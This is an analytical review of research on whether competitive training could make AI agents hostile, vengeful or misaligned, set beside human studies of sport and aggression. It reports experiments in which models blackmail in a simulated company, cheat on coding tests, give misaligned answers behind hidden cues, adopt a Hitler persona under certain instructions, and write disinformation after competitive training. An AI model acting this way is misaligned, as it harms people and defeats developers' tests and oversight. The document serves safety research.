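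Newer data cast doubt on the effect. Collins (2026), in *‘Family Violence and Football’ at 15*, applied a similar model to the years 2000 to 2024, with 16 teams and 2,789 agencies, and found no significant effect of unexpected losses. In the states that Card and Dahl studied, one version of the model showed an increase of about 7.5%, but the increase was no longer significant when Collins added the pre-game forecasts.

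This null result may rest on misclassified games. According to Collins's summary figures, local teams were clear favourites in 24.8% of the observations and lost as clear favourites in 18.8%, which would mean that favourites lost three quarters of their games. That is hard to believe. However, Collins also describes a study by Arnesen and Matsuzawa that found no effect in states without legal sports betting and an increase of about 10% in states with it, so some of the anger may be about lost money. Betting can't easily explain the original result, since Card and Dahl's data end in 2006, long before mobile betting became legal.

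### Loyalty to a side

A fan who hasn't bet on a game loses nothing when his team loses, so the defeat upsets him only because he already cares about the team. Experiments on fans can therefore separate this attachment from the experience of playing. In *Football Fan Aggression*, supporters watched a summary of a match that their team lost to its main rival, then chose how much hot sauce a rival fan would have to eat. The study linked aggression to a low resting level of cortisol, a stress hormone. But every participant watched their team lose, so the study can't show how much of the aggression the defeat caused.

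In the most famous study of rival groups, Robbers Cave, published by Muzafer Sherif and colleagues in 1961, groups of boys at a summer camp competed in games. Breuer and colleagues list it among the studies that used games to frustrate people. That frustration makes the study hard to interpret, because a boy may turn on the other group because he belongs to his own or because the others have just beaten him. Separating these causes would require studying groups that never compete, and contests between people who belong to no group. A 2012 experiment by Velez and colleagues, which Breuer and colleagues also cite, provides some evidence that the causes are distinct, since players reported similar frustration whether their opponent came from their own group or another one.

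Evolution may explain why people take sides so readily. According to Macé and colleagues, few people have a general wish to harm others, but more have a wish to harm outsiders. One hypothesis is that groups of early humans competed for mates, so men who attacked other groups left more descendants. Harming people outside the family could also help relatives who carry the same genes.

A mathematical model in *Prejudice driven spite* (Patra, Zephania and Chakraborty, 2025) shows how hostility to outsiders could spread without any emotion. The model uses the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of 1 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. Each player takes both roles, with a usual offer of 0.1 or 0.5 and a usual minimum demand of 0.1 or 0.5. A spiteful player offers 0.1 but demands 0.5.

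Some players are also prejudiced, which means that they give better terms to other prejudiced players. They raise a low offer and lower a high demand by an amount e. Two players who are both spiteful and prejudiced therefore reach a deal if

$$0.1 + e \;\ge\; 0.5 - e, \quad\text{that is, if } e \ge 0.2$$

Below this threshold they reject each other's offers and earn nothing together. Above it they trade with each other but still treat outsiders badly. Patra and colleagues simulated populations in which higher-earning strategies spread, and spite suddenly became dominant at the threshold. The model assumes prejudice from the start, so it can't explain where prejudice comes from. It shows that the gains from kindness to insiders can offset the losses from cruelty to everyone else, which could also happen in a population of programs.

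### Agents that can't stay angry

A from-scratch agent has no innate anger or loyalty. Training might still create a state that works like anger, but the state could outlast a match only if something stored it. Suppose the agent has a memory m that it updates at every step. Its behaviour follows

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o_t, m_t) \qquad\qquad m_{t+1} = f_\theta(m_t, o_t) \qquad\qquad m_0 = 0$$

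where o is what the agent observes, a is its action, and θ stands for the parameters. The last equation resets the memory at the start of each episode. If one match is one episode, nothing about a defeat reaches the next match except through θ.

With fixed parameters, such an agent behaves the same way on average after a defeat as after a victory if the next situation is the same, and researchers can check this. No mood can carry over, however strongly the agent reacted during the match. The argument fails if a developer lets one episode span several matches or keeps the memory running after deployment, because a state that began with a defeat in one match could then affect the next.

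When an agent loses during training, the policy-gradient update changes its parameters so that it becomes slightly less likely to attack again if it attacked its opponent, and slightly more likely to attack if it left its opponent alone. Frustration, by contrast, is supposed to make people more aggressive whatever they did.

Trained agents have an equally limited counterpart to group loyalty. Their reward and observations determine who counts as a team-mate. If a developer trains red and blue agents and rewards each for its own colour's total score, the agents may learn to protect their own colour and attack the other. They could not favour their own side if they had no way, by colour or otherwise, to tell team-mates from opponents. If the developer changed the reward so that red and blue shared a score, further training would favour cooperation between them. Human fans, by contrast, can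 stay loyal for decades to a club that mostly disappoints them.

A red agent might keep attacking blue ones in a new task where it gains nothing by it. Habit explains this apparent group hatred, because blue had reliably signaled that an attack would be rewarded. If that explanation is right, the agent would also attack a blue stranger that had never belonged to the other team, and perhaps a blue box.

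Training could also make hostility to outsiders useful in itself. Macé and colleagues suggest watching for training in which groups of related agents compete for scarce resources, or in which whole groups are selected by how well they do against others. Such hostility may have evolved in people under similar conditions. Ordinary two-player self-play includes neither groups nor relatives.

### Revenge that training could teach

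One might object that an agent doesn't need human emotions to become vengeful. Revenge deters attacks, so training could favour vengeful agents. Macé and colleagues add that a preference for punishing wrongdoers may be simpler to learn than how to calculate when punishment is worthwhile. An agent with such a preference would retaliate as an angry person does, whether or not it felt anything.

This is possible for agents with memory, and it needs no evolved equipment. But retaliation alone would not show it, because an agent that only wants to prevent the next attack also retaliates. So does an agent that attacks everyone. The three differ in other situations:

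| Situation | Agent that deters | Vengeful agent | Agent that attacks out of habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival attacked it, and more rounds follow | Attacks | Attacks | Attacks |
| A rival attacked it, and this is the last round | Doesn't attack | Attacks | Attacks |
| The rival has never attacked anyone | Doesn't attack | Doesn't attack | Attacks |

The last-round test works only if the agent loses something by attacking and can tell that the round is the last. If it can't tell, it may retaliate only because it expects more rounds. Researchers could show it a round counter and check that it uses the counter in other decisions.

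Researchers would also have to test the agent outside the conditions of training. If the agent often met final rounds in training, revenge there reduced its reward with no later benefit, so the updates would tend to remove it. Vengefulness is more likely to survive where training never punished it, for example with a rival that is about to leave the game for good. If an agent gave up reward to harm such a rival, spared harmless ones, and stopped when researchers erased its memory of the attack, that would be good evidence of a counterpart to human vengefulness, but only toward the rival that attacked it. Spillover of the kind in Card and Dahl's data would require the agent to respond to the attack by harming someone else.

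### Emotion concepts in language models

Language models start from a different position because they learn from human writing, and people write constantly about anger, humiliation and revenge. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic found 171 patterns in the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotion concepts such as frustration and desperation. They then strengthened or weakened some of these patterns while the model worked, a technique called steering. In a simulated company, the model resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs without steering. With "desperate" strengthened and "calm" suppressed, the rate rose to 72%, and steering in the opposite direction reduced it to zero.

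This is much better evidence than a model's angry wording, because the researchers changed the supposed emotion directly and the harmful choices changed with it. It also answers the common doubt that such patterns may show only which words tend to occur together, since word associations alone don't predict that changing a pattern will change how often a model blackmails someone. The doubt still applies to studies that only find a pattern, because *World Properties without World Models* (2026) shows that static word vectors, which give each word a fixed list of numbers whatever the context, reproduce much of the evidence that models represent emotion concepts.

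Similar patterns exist in much smaller models. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) examined nine of them and found that steering changed behaviour at every size tested, from 124 million to 3 billion parameters. It also had odd side effects, such as making a multilingual model produce Chinese text. Steering is imprecise, and some of the behaviour it produces may come from disrupting the model. Disruption alone probably doesn't explain the blackmail result, because steering in opposite directions had opposite effects.

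Researchers have also steered models towards hostility to outsiders. *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (2025) simulated groups of language-model agents and extracted a hostility pattern by comparing the model's activity during hostile and non-hostile responses. Strengthening this pattern raised the average hostility of responses in encounters with outsiders from 1.63 to 4.44 on a 5-point scale. The large increase is not very surprising, because a pattern taken from hostile responses should produce more of them. The ratings also don't show that the model favoured its own group before steering, when its hostility was low.

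As its title indicates, the study attributes the conflict mainly to perceived realistic threats, psychologists' term for threats to things like safety and resources. If so, the agents may have been hostile more because of what they stood to lose than out of loyalty. A language model could still have learned group loyalty from the large amount of text that fans and nationalists have written. To test for loyalty alone, researchers could assign a model to a named team with no prize at stake and see whether it harms members of the other team more than it harms people on no team. Swapping the team names would show whether the model was reacting to its assigned side or to the names' existing associations.

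What a steered model says can be a misleading guide to what it does. In *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), researchers strengthened a pattern for forgiveness in a model and tested it in games where a partner had wronged it. Another language model rated its answers as more forgiving in every game, but its choices became less forgiving in a trust game, a game with costly punishment and a game about choosing partners. Rating how hostile a model's text is therefore can't replace counting its harmful choices.

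Steering is also limited as evidence about contests because researchers impose the emotion, and a defeat may never produce it at the same strength. *Outraged AI* (2025) comes closer to a natural trigger. It compared 4,068 agents, based on four models, with 1,017 people in a game where a bystander can pay to punish someone who has treated another player unfairly. It concludes that the models gave priority to emotion over cost. But many people approve of such punishment, and the bystander hadn't lost a contest.

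### Whether the feeling lasts

Goldenberg and Gross argue that Claude represents emotions without having them. When a person becomes afraid, attention narrows, decisions speed up and the body prepares to act, and these changes last long enough to shape an episode of behaviour. A language model, they say, runs the same fixed sequence of computations for each piece of text it produces. An emotion pattern influences the output like any other feature of the context, without reorganizing how the model works.

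Part of this argument is unconvincing. A fixed sequence of computations can weigh information differently at different times, and language models give earlier words more or less weight depending on the context. A pattern can also make a model more harmful whether or not it deserves to be called an emotion. But the point about duration is important for spillover, because a pattern that is active while the model reads about its defeat can lead to harm in a later task only if it is also active during that task.

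A person can stay irritable after forgetting the cause, but a model with fixed parameters can't stay angry about a match it has no record of. The football data suggest that human anger fades, whereas a model that keeps notes on who cheated it could react to them months later as if the offence were new.

Experiments so far show little sign that language-model agents hold lasting grudges. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), agents played a game in which players contribute to a common pot and can punish each other. People who are punished sometimes retaliate in a later round, but the agents showed almost no such tendency. Across model sizes, the correlation between how much punishment an agent had just received and how much it handed out a round later ranged from −0.13 to 0.12.

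Another experiment did produce retaliation. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), an agent repeatedly chose an amount x₁ and its opponent an amount x₂. As the agent increased x₁, its profit changed at the rate 15 − 2x₁ − x₂. In round 6, the researchers made the opponent break cooperation by choosing 5.625, and the agent answered with 5.0. The most profitable answer was about 4.69, so most of the apparent revenge was self-interest. The extra 0.31 reduced the agent's profit by only about 0.1. When the opponent cut its amount to 2.5 in the next round, the agent went back to 3.75, although 6.25 would have earned it more at that moment, so its anger, if it had any, ended after one conciliatory move.

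Even when researchers deliberately induce anger, its effects vary between models. *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026) put agents through two blocks of a gambling task. Anger made one model, Qwen2.5-7B, settle on a choice much earlier and made another, GPT-oss-20b, explore for longer. It had no significant effect on the quality of any model's decisions in the second block. Choices in this task harm nobody else, so the study doesn't measure aggression. But if induced anger can affect two models in opposite ways, developers can't use findings about angry people to predict what either model will do after losing.

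## Culture, the rules of a game and human text

Most people who get angry during a match hurt nobody afterwards. One reason may be that parents, coaches and team-mates have taught them that a game's rules apply only until it ends. A footballer knows, for example, that he is allowed to knock an opponent over while going for the ball but not to do the same to someone in a supermarket queue. An agent that was never taught this may lack the same restraint.

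### Looser standards inside the game

Bracketed morality is the practice by which people apply looser moral standards inside a game than in ordinary life. *Divergence in Moral Reasoning About Sport and Everyday Life* (Bredemeier and Shields, 1984) compared how 120 basketball players, swimmers and non-athletes reasoned about hypothetical dilemmas, some set in sport and some in everyday life. Kavussanu and Ring (2021) report in *Bracketed Morality in Adolescent Football Players* that this early work found some evidence that both athletes and non-athletes reasoned more egocentrically about sport than about everyday life.

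People may not need years of serious competition to learn the double standard. In two later studies of children aged 10 to 13 at a summer sports camp, Bredemeier found it only among the older children. By that age they may have learned how people talk about games, or they may just have become better at telling situations apart.

Sport relaxes ordinary moral rules only within limits. In one group of athletes, all but one accepted mild aggression as part of the game. But Bredemeier and Shields argued in 1986 that any morally mature person would reject an act meant to leave an opponent impaired in everyday life.

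How people reason about a story may differ from how they act, so later studies asked athletes about their own behaviour. In *Bracketed Morality Revisited* (2013), Kavussanu and colleagues surveyed two groups of student athletes, one of 331 and one of 372. The students reported behaving more antisocially towards opponents than towards fellow students at university, and helping and encouraging team-mates more than they did fellow students.

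Kavussanu and Ring asked 602 footballers, aged 12 to 18, how often they did things like trying to injure an opponent, from 1 (never) to 5 (very often). They also asked about similar behavior toward classmates. Girls scored 0.16 points higher for opponents than for classmates at every age. Among boys, the difference grew from −0.16 at age 12 to 0.14 at 15 and 0.44 at 18, although the last figure is unreliable because only about 2% of the players were 18.

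The rise with age would fit with boys learning a standard through football, but the researchers surveyed each player only once, so gentler boys may instead have quit the game as they got older. Football also offers more chances to injure someone than a maths lesson does, so a player with the same standards in both places could still report more attempts on the pitch.

To test directly for looser standards, Kavussanu and Ring measured moral disengagement, which is how people excuse to themselves the harm they do. One item was the statement that insults among players don't really hurt anyone. Players excused harm slightly more in sport than at school, but this accounted for only about 0.03 points of the 0.13-point difference in antisocial behaviour.

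### Signs of a leak

A boundary of this kind leaks if competing changes how people behave outside the game. In *Bracketed Morality Revisited*, the students who behaved worst in sport also tended to behave worst at university. This correlation does not by itself show a leak, because aggressive people are probably aggressive in both places. If every athlete behaved exactly one point worse on the pitch than at university, the correlation would be perfect, yet sport might still have had no effect on anyone's conduct at university.

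A difference between athletes and other people in everyday life would be better evidence. In 1986, Bredemeier and Shields reported that college basketball players reasoned less maturely than non-athletes about both everyday and sporting dilemmas, but they found no such difference among high-school basketball players or college swimmers. *The relationship between goal orientation, sportspersonship, and sport participation on moral reasoning* found that taking part in sport affected moral judgements only in sporting scenarios.

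These comparisons share a weakness with the surveys on competitive gaming. People choose whether to play sport, so the comparisons can't settle whether behaviour in a game carries over outside it. The Saboteur card game is slightly better evidence that it doesn't, since players who had spent the game attacking others were not detectably harsher to a stranger. The family violence that Card and Dahl linked to televised defeats, if the link is real, suggests that anger over a game can carry over even when everyone involved understands that the game is separate from ordinary life.

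### Agents with no idea of a game

A from-scratch agent doesn't know that something is only a game. Every episode it experiences counts towards reward, and it has no ordinary life to compare those episodes with. If it behaves differently in two settings, it must have learned during training to tell them apart by some cue, like the scoreboard in the earlier invented example.

A developer can supply such a cue deliberately, with an input that is 1 during a match and 0 otherwise, like a referee's whistle. But an agent that has learned to attack only when the input is 1 may attack the workers in a warehouse if a programming error sets the input to 1 there. A person who heard a whistle in a warehouse wouldn't start tackling coworkers, because people also consider where they are, what the activity is for and whether the others have agreed to play.

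People can also adopt a new boundary after hearing about it once. A child who has never played dodgeball can learn in a sentence or two that throwing balls at people is all right until the game ends. The policies in Gathering take in pictures of a map, so nobody can explain a boundary to them. They would need many episodes on both sides of it to learn it.

### Norms that models inherit from text

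Language models train on many match reports, rulebooks and arguments about sportsmanship. Since even non-athletes seem to have the double standard, a model could perhaps acquire it from text without competing. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, but experiments on cooperation give some idea of how stable inherited norms are.

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games. One was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player either cooperates or defects. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, a player always earns more by defecting, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.

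The models scored similarly on strategic skill. For example, the standard deviation of their scores for coordinating with another player was only 6% of the average. But their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time when they play a single round.

| Developer | Range of cooperation | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 39.3–71.5% | Smaller Haiku models near 40%, larger models at 69% or more |
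| Google | 8.3–56.8% | Flash models rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over several generations |
| OpenAI | 1.5–53.7% | Small models fell from 50.3% to 1.5%, but the larger GPT-5.4 reached 48.4% |

Affonso found that the developer predicted cooperation better than a model's size, generation or reasoning ability. Yet models from the same developer can differ greatly. The fall in cooperation across OpenAI's models also involves a change in size, from a "mini" model to a "nano" one. Because cooperation shifts so much between generations, the figures may not hold for newer models.

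The developers presumably train on much of the same public text, most of which approves of cooperation. If that text determined how a model plays, the models should be much more alike than they are. So what developers do after pretraining can probably strengthen a norm learned from that text or largely override it. The comparison can't prove this, because developers also choose and filter their pretraining text differently.

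Cooperation in the last round is more revealing, because the other player can no longer respond to a defection. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 56.9% of the time in round 10, while people usually cooperate 10 to 20% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 86.9% of the time in the first round and never in the last. Affonso suggests that the Claude models may treat cooperation as valuable in itself, but acknowledges that they may just fail to apply the usual reasoning about last rounds. Bystanders often can't punish an agent later, so an agent that cooperates only while defection has consequences would give them little protection.

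Defecting always earns the defector an extra point or two, however, so it is not the same as aggression. A model that defects for points might not harm a stranger when doing so earns nothing.

### When the norm depends on a word

Another experiment suggests that an apparent norm can be very shallow. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had four open models play 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against themselves. They measured the distance between each pair's choices and the game's only Nash equilibrium, the outcome in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In this game, that is mutual defection. If the two players cooperate in fractions p and q of the rounds, the distance is

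$$d = \sqrt{2(p^2 + q^2)}$$

This score is 0 if both sides always defect and 2 if both always cooperate. When the researchers asked only for a choice, the three larger models, with 32 to 72 billion parameters, scored exactly 2 in every run. The smallest, Llama-3-8B, scored 0.04, which means it cooperated in about 2% of rounds if both sides cooperated equally often.

The larger models kept cooperating when the researchers removed the name of the game or rescaled the payoffs. But the near-total cooperation ended when the researchers replaced the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" with neutral labels. The incentives had not changed, so the models had apparently been responding to the words.

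Removing the words did not make the models good strategists. In 48 randomly generated games with neutral wording, Qwen2.5-72B came close to an equilibrium in 42% of cases and Llama-3-70B in none. The word "Cooperate" was therefore not masking an ability to defect for sound strategic reasons.

Step-by-step reasoning also weakened the effect, even with the original words. Llama-3-70B went from cooperating in every round to almost never cooperating, and the two Qwen models cooperated in roughly 15 to 22% of rounds on average. The prompt stated that mutual defection was the equilibrium, but removing that statement made no difference.

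In Affonso's study, the options were labeled only with arbitrary letters, but many models, mostly newer ones, still cooperated often. Several of them wrote about cooperation and defection in their reasoning. The payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 are those of the textbook prisoner's dilemma, so a model can recognize the game and recall what people say about it. Neutral labels therefore remove only one of the ways a model can inherit a norm from human text.

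People also respond to wording. In Harbring and Irlenbusch's experiment, calling sabotage "sabotage" seems to have reduced it among workers with fixed pay. If a model's restraint depends on wording, it may disappear in real tasks where the harm has a technical name. For example, a model that won't "sabotage a rival" might still choose to "reallocate bandwidth" with the same effect. To test for spillover, researchers would need to describe the same harmful option in both moral and neutral words.

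### Permission during training

Inoculation prompting resembles bracketed morality. Developers tell a model that an otherwise bad behaviour is allowed during training, so that it spreads less to other settings. For example, they might tell the model that it may cheat on a coding task's tests. The aim is to prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour leads a model to behave badly more broadly.

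A small invented model shows why this could work. Let c be 1 if the prompt gives permission to cheat and 0 otherwise, and let the probability p of cheating follow

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = w_0 + w_c\,c$$

The model initially cheats 5% of the time without permission, a log-odds of −2.9. Training then rewards cheating until the model cheats 99% of the time in training, a log-odds of 4.6. If the training prompts contain no permission, the general weight w₀ has to rise by the full 7.5, and the model ends up cheating 99% of the time without permission.

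Now suppose the training prompts do give permission, and the model already cheats 90% of the time in response. Training has to add only 2.4. Because c is always 1, both weights get the same updates, and each gains 1.2. Without permission, the model then cheats 15% of the time.

| Invented training | Cheating before, without / with permission | Cheating after, without / with permission |
|---|---|---|
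| No permission in the prompts | 5% / – | 99% / – |
| Permission that the agent can't interpret | 5% / 5% | 70% / 99% |
| Permission that the model already follows | 5% / 90% | 15% / 99% |

The middle row describes a from-scratch agent, for which the permission is just another cue. It starts with no effect, so training has to add 7.5, and half of that goes to the general weight. A permission works much better if the model can already interpret it, and it is pretraining on human text that makes this possible. (The numbers are only illustrative, since a real model has billions of weights and need not divide the change equally.)

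Permission may also change which character the training brings out. A programmer who secretly writes insecure code is presumably malicious, but one who writes it for a security course may just be helpful. "Emergent Misalignment" suggests this explanation for its finding that models trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching did not become broadly misaligned on the usual tests.

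MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) tested inoculation prompting in reinforcement learning at Anthropic, under conditions close to those the company uses for its commercial models, and found that it substantially reduced emergent misalignment. Their experiment is closer to training on contests than most work on the subject, which uses example answers instead of reward.

### Misbehaviour behind a trigger

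The last column of the invented table shows that the model still cheats 99% of the time when the permission comes back. A test without permission would never reveal this weakness. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that real models can have the same weakness after several common attempts to prevent emergent misalignment. They asked models open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and counted misaligned answers with and without cues from the training data.

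| Training | Cue added to the question | Misaligned answers, without / with cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat | Format the answer as a Python string | Under 0.4% / 22.3% |
| GPT-4o on insecure code, then 10,000 examples of good behaviour | Format the answer as a Python string | Near 0% / 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1 on insecure code requested for teaching | Say that the answer is for a class | Near 0% / 7.1% |
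| GPT-4o on 20% poisonous fish recipes and 80% harmless other recipes | "Fishing trip" instead of "road trip" | 0% / 8.7% |

The fish result concerns a single question, about being bored on a trip. The second result is weak, since only about one answer in 250 was misaligned even with the cue. But mixing in harmless data clearly did not remove the misbehaviour. When 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o looked almost perfectly aligned in ordinary tests but gave misaligned answers 25% of the time with the cue.

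Inoculation prompting had the same weakness. In one test, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format, and 3,000 harmless examples. When they asked its name using that format, the model claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time. They trained other copies with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without the instruction, most of these copies claimed to be Hitler no more than 1% of the time, but the rate was close to 100% when it was present.

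An instruction with the opposite meaning, never to adopt unexpected characters, also brought back the Hitler persona in a substantial share of answers. Some instructions that shared only a few words with the original did too. With a different inoculation prompt, only very similar instructions had this effect, so the choice of wording matters a great deal.

The danger may be smaller when a model learns from its own answers, as it does in reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions under an instruction that allowed them. With that instruction present, 21.6% of its answers to the unrelated test questions were misaligned if it had learned from another model's false answers, and 11.6% if it had learned from its own. When it had learned from its own, similar or opposite instructions no longer triggered any misalignment. A second model,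 Qwen3-32B, did not benefit in this way.

Even if a model trained on contests shows no problems on ordinary questions, developers should therefore also test it with rivals, rankings and scores in the prompt, including on tasks that aren't contests.

### How far the likeness goes

Bracketed morality and inoculation prompting both allow conduct in one setting that would be wrong elsewhere, and both are supposed to leave behaviour elsewhere unchanged. In either case, a test that covers only the ordinary setting can miss what happens where that conduct is allowed.

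But a person understands the permission. A player told "no tackling today" tackles less, whereas some of the inoculated models adopted an unexpected character when told never to adopt one. People can also ask what a rule is for, notice that someone has stopped playing, and apply the idea to a game they have never seen.

In a model, the permission shapes the training update by changing how likely the behaviour already is. This affects how much training has to change and which cues the change becomes attached to. The model's ability to interpret language helps at the start, as the invented example shows, but the trained behaviour is not guaranteed to keep following the meaning of the words. When GPT-4.1 learned from its own answers, its behaviour followed the meaning more closely, so how far the comparison with humans fails depends on the training.

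A footballer learns what the game permits from a culture in which referees, opponents and spectators correct him for years, and he can feel ashamed when he goes too far. An AI agent's permission comes from an inoculation prompt, which a developer writes for a particular kind of training, often in a single sentence. If the developer doesn't foresee a form of harm that a contest rewards, the permission may not cover it.

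### Rules and values under opposing rewards

Giving a model firm principles before it competes might avoid the need for permission. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested whether such principles survive later training that rewards breaking them. They used character training, which teaches a model to behave according to a written description of its character, on gpt-oss-20b, an open model with 20 billion parameters. The description contained five rules, including to avoid harm, to be honest and never to game an evaluation.

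One version stated the rules without a reason. Another told the model to follow them because its constitution assigned them. A third derived the other rules from the value of loyalty to America. In that version, for example, the model was supposed to avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust.

The researchers then rewarded the models for answering harmful requests, but only those written as maths problems. After 60 steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of these requests, up from 8%, while the character-trained models did so for 60%. After 120 steps there was little difference between them, so character training had slowed the change but not prevented it. A model trained without the rule against harm changed just as slowly, so the rule doesn't seem to explain the delay.

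In 92% of the character-trained models' harmful answers, the reasoning included an excuse for why the rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the original model. One excuse was that a shiv, a makeshift knife, was "just a small weapon". These excuses resemble the footballers' moral disengagement because both leave the rule in place and give a reason for an exception. They don't show that the models felt any discomfort that prompted the excuses.

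Some effects of the character training did persist outside the rewarded behaviour. Khursheed and colleagues also rewarded models for cheating on coding tasks, and the character-trained models learned to cheat on those tasks. But on short written tasks unlike those in training, they cheated only about half as often as the original model did after the same training. After the training on harmful requests, the original model lied more often, while the character-trained models lied hardly more than before. However, all the models became more willing to take harmful actions in a simulated workplace.

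If contests have similar effects, principles from earlier training would do little to stop a model from learning harmful behavior that helps it win, but they might limit how far that behavior spreads to other situations. The model would be roughly like a player who fouls whenever fouling helps win the game but is considerate at home. However, the experiment did not involve rivals, and a contest might reward harm less consistently than it did.

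Basing the rules on a value made little difference. The three versions produced similar rates of harmful answers and similar excuses, and the two versions tested on coding learned to cheat to about the same extent. But Khursheed and colleagues put each version through character training only once, in one fairly small model. Loyalty to a country is also an odd reason for not helping people make weapons. A model that had learned to avoid harm because it hurts the victim might behave differently. In earlier work on model specifications, Li and colleagues found that explaining the values behind rules made models less likely to reinterpret them.

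## What competitive training has been shown to do to language models

Khursheed and colleagues rewarded harmful answers directly, but most competitive training rewards only winning, so a model learns to do harm only if that helps it win. Researchers have trained language models to compete at board games, card games and sales pitches, but few checked afterwards how the models treated anyone else.

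### Self-play with a winner and a loser

In the purest form of competitive training, a model plays a zero-sum game against itself. SPIRAL (Liu and colleagues, 2025) used three text games: tic-tac-toe, a poker game with three cards, and a trading game. For GameSmith, Li and colleagues had a language model write 26 more. Automatic tests checked, among other things, that the two players' rewards always summed to zero. Changing the rules, board size and notation brought the total to 336 variants.

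Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 45.5% on 13 benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge, logic and keeping track of objects before training, and 64.9% after. Most of the gain came from the first stage, distillation, in which the model learned to imitate a larger model's written reasoning and game moves. This raised the average to 62.5%. Self-play, in which the model played games against itself, then added 2.4 points, about an eighth of the total gain. In three other models, self-play added between 0.3 and 2.8 points.

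Distillation doesn't need games either. When the small model imitated the same larger model's solutions to ordinary reasoning problems, its average reached 60.8%. These results are therefore weak evidence about how competing affects a model's reasoning, and no evidence about how it affects conduct, because solving a math problem gives a model no chance to hurt anyone. A model's average could rise even if it also became more willing to cheat.

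The trading games would be a good place to look for spillover. In ordinary trade, both sides can gain, because each may value the other's goods more than its own. These games are zero-sum, so no deal can improve both players' chances of winning. Suppose the player who gains more from trading wins, and a swap would give the model 2 points and its partner 3. Accepting would make the model more likely to lose, so training should teach it to refuse.

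If the model later bargains for a customer who only wants as many points as possible, refusing the same swap would leave the customer 2 points worse off and the other side 3 points worse off, with no gain to anyone. The model would have learned to do this harm from a game without any lying or violence. Researchers could offer such swaps to a model trained by self-play and to a copy trained only by distillation, and compare how often each refuses.

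### Cooperation after tic-tac-toe

Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MARSHAL*, tested competitively trained models on a cooperative game. They trained separate copies of Qwen3-4B by self-play on tic-tac-toe, three-card poker and Mini Hanabi, and another copy on all three. In Mini Hanabi, two players hold cards that only their partner can see. They give each other hints, try to play the cards in the right order, and share a score from 0 to 4.

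| Games used in training | Mini Hanabi score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.20 |
| Poker | 1.80 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 2.02 |
| Mini Hanabi | 2.22 |
| All three | 2.17 |
| Tic-tac-toe and poker together | 0.98 |

Training on tic-tac-toe alone produced about 80% of the improvement that training on Mini Hanabi did. But both players in the test were copies of the same model, and neither could gain by letting the other down, so the result doesn't show that competing made the model more cooperative. A model that scores well with a copy of itself may still behave badly towards others. Of the cooks that Lauffer and colleagues trained in Overcooked, for example, each worked well with its own copies but sabotaged the others.

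Some of the improvement in Hanabi may have little to do with cooperation. A player who gives a very long answer or one in the wrong format loses the game for both players, so Yuan and colleagues penalised long answers during training. A tic-tac-toe model trained without this penalty lost 20.4% of its Mini Hanabi games to overlong answers and scored 1.53, while the model trained with it lost 9.6% that way and scored 2.02. Practice at any game that teaches a model to answer briefly and in the right format could therefore raise its Hanabi score.

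The last row of the table is puzzling. Training on tic-tac-toe or poker alone improved the model's Hanabi score, but training on both left it below the untrained model's. Yuan and colleagues attribute the low score to the lack of cooperative games in training, but that doesn't explain why either competitive game alone helped. Perhaps results vary a lot from one training run to another.

A low score in a cooperative game isn't evidence of hostility. One model trained at poker against a fixed expert scored 0 in Mini Hanabi, but it also lost every game of tic-tac-toe. A hostile model would presumably still play to win at tic-tac-toe, so this one had more likely stopped giving usable answers.

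Yuan and colleagues also tested their models in teams that answer exam questions, either by debating before a judge or by working together. Training on all three games raised average accuracy from 72.5% to 76.0% in debate and from 79.1% to 82.2% in teamwork. The model trained only on tic-tac-toe and poker reached 80.3% in teamwork, so competing didn't make it a worse team-mate than the untrained model, at least by this measure.

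In the analysis of failed debates, "inter-agent misalignment" became less common after training. This category covers failures such as ignoring another agent's input or drifting away from the task, though its name suggests a measure of how models treat each other. Because the analysis covers only failed debates, a debater could mislead the judge without being counted if the team still gave the right answer.

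### Competing for approval

The experiments in *Moloch's Bargain* measure harm. El and Zou trained two 8-billion-parameter models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty people, who each chose the message they preferred. One method trained the model to write messages more like the winner and discarded the loser. A second method also trained the model to predict what the audience would think of both messages.

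GPT-4o then checked messages about new products, candidates and stories for harmful content. The table shows the percentage of messages it flagged before and after training with the second method.

| Harmful content | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9 → 1.3 | 2.3 → 2.6 |
| Populist rhetoric in election messages | 26.7 → 29.9 | 23.0 → 25.0 |
| Disinformation in election messages | 5.7 → 7.2 | 5.1 → 6.4 |
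| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6 → 1.9 | 1.0 → 1.4 |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7 → 4.8 | 7.8 → 5.5 |

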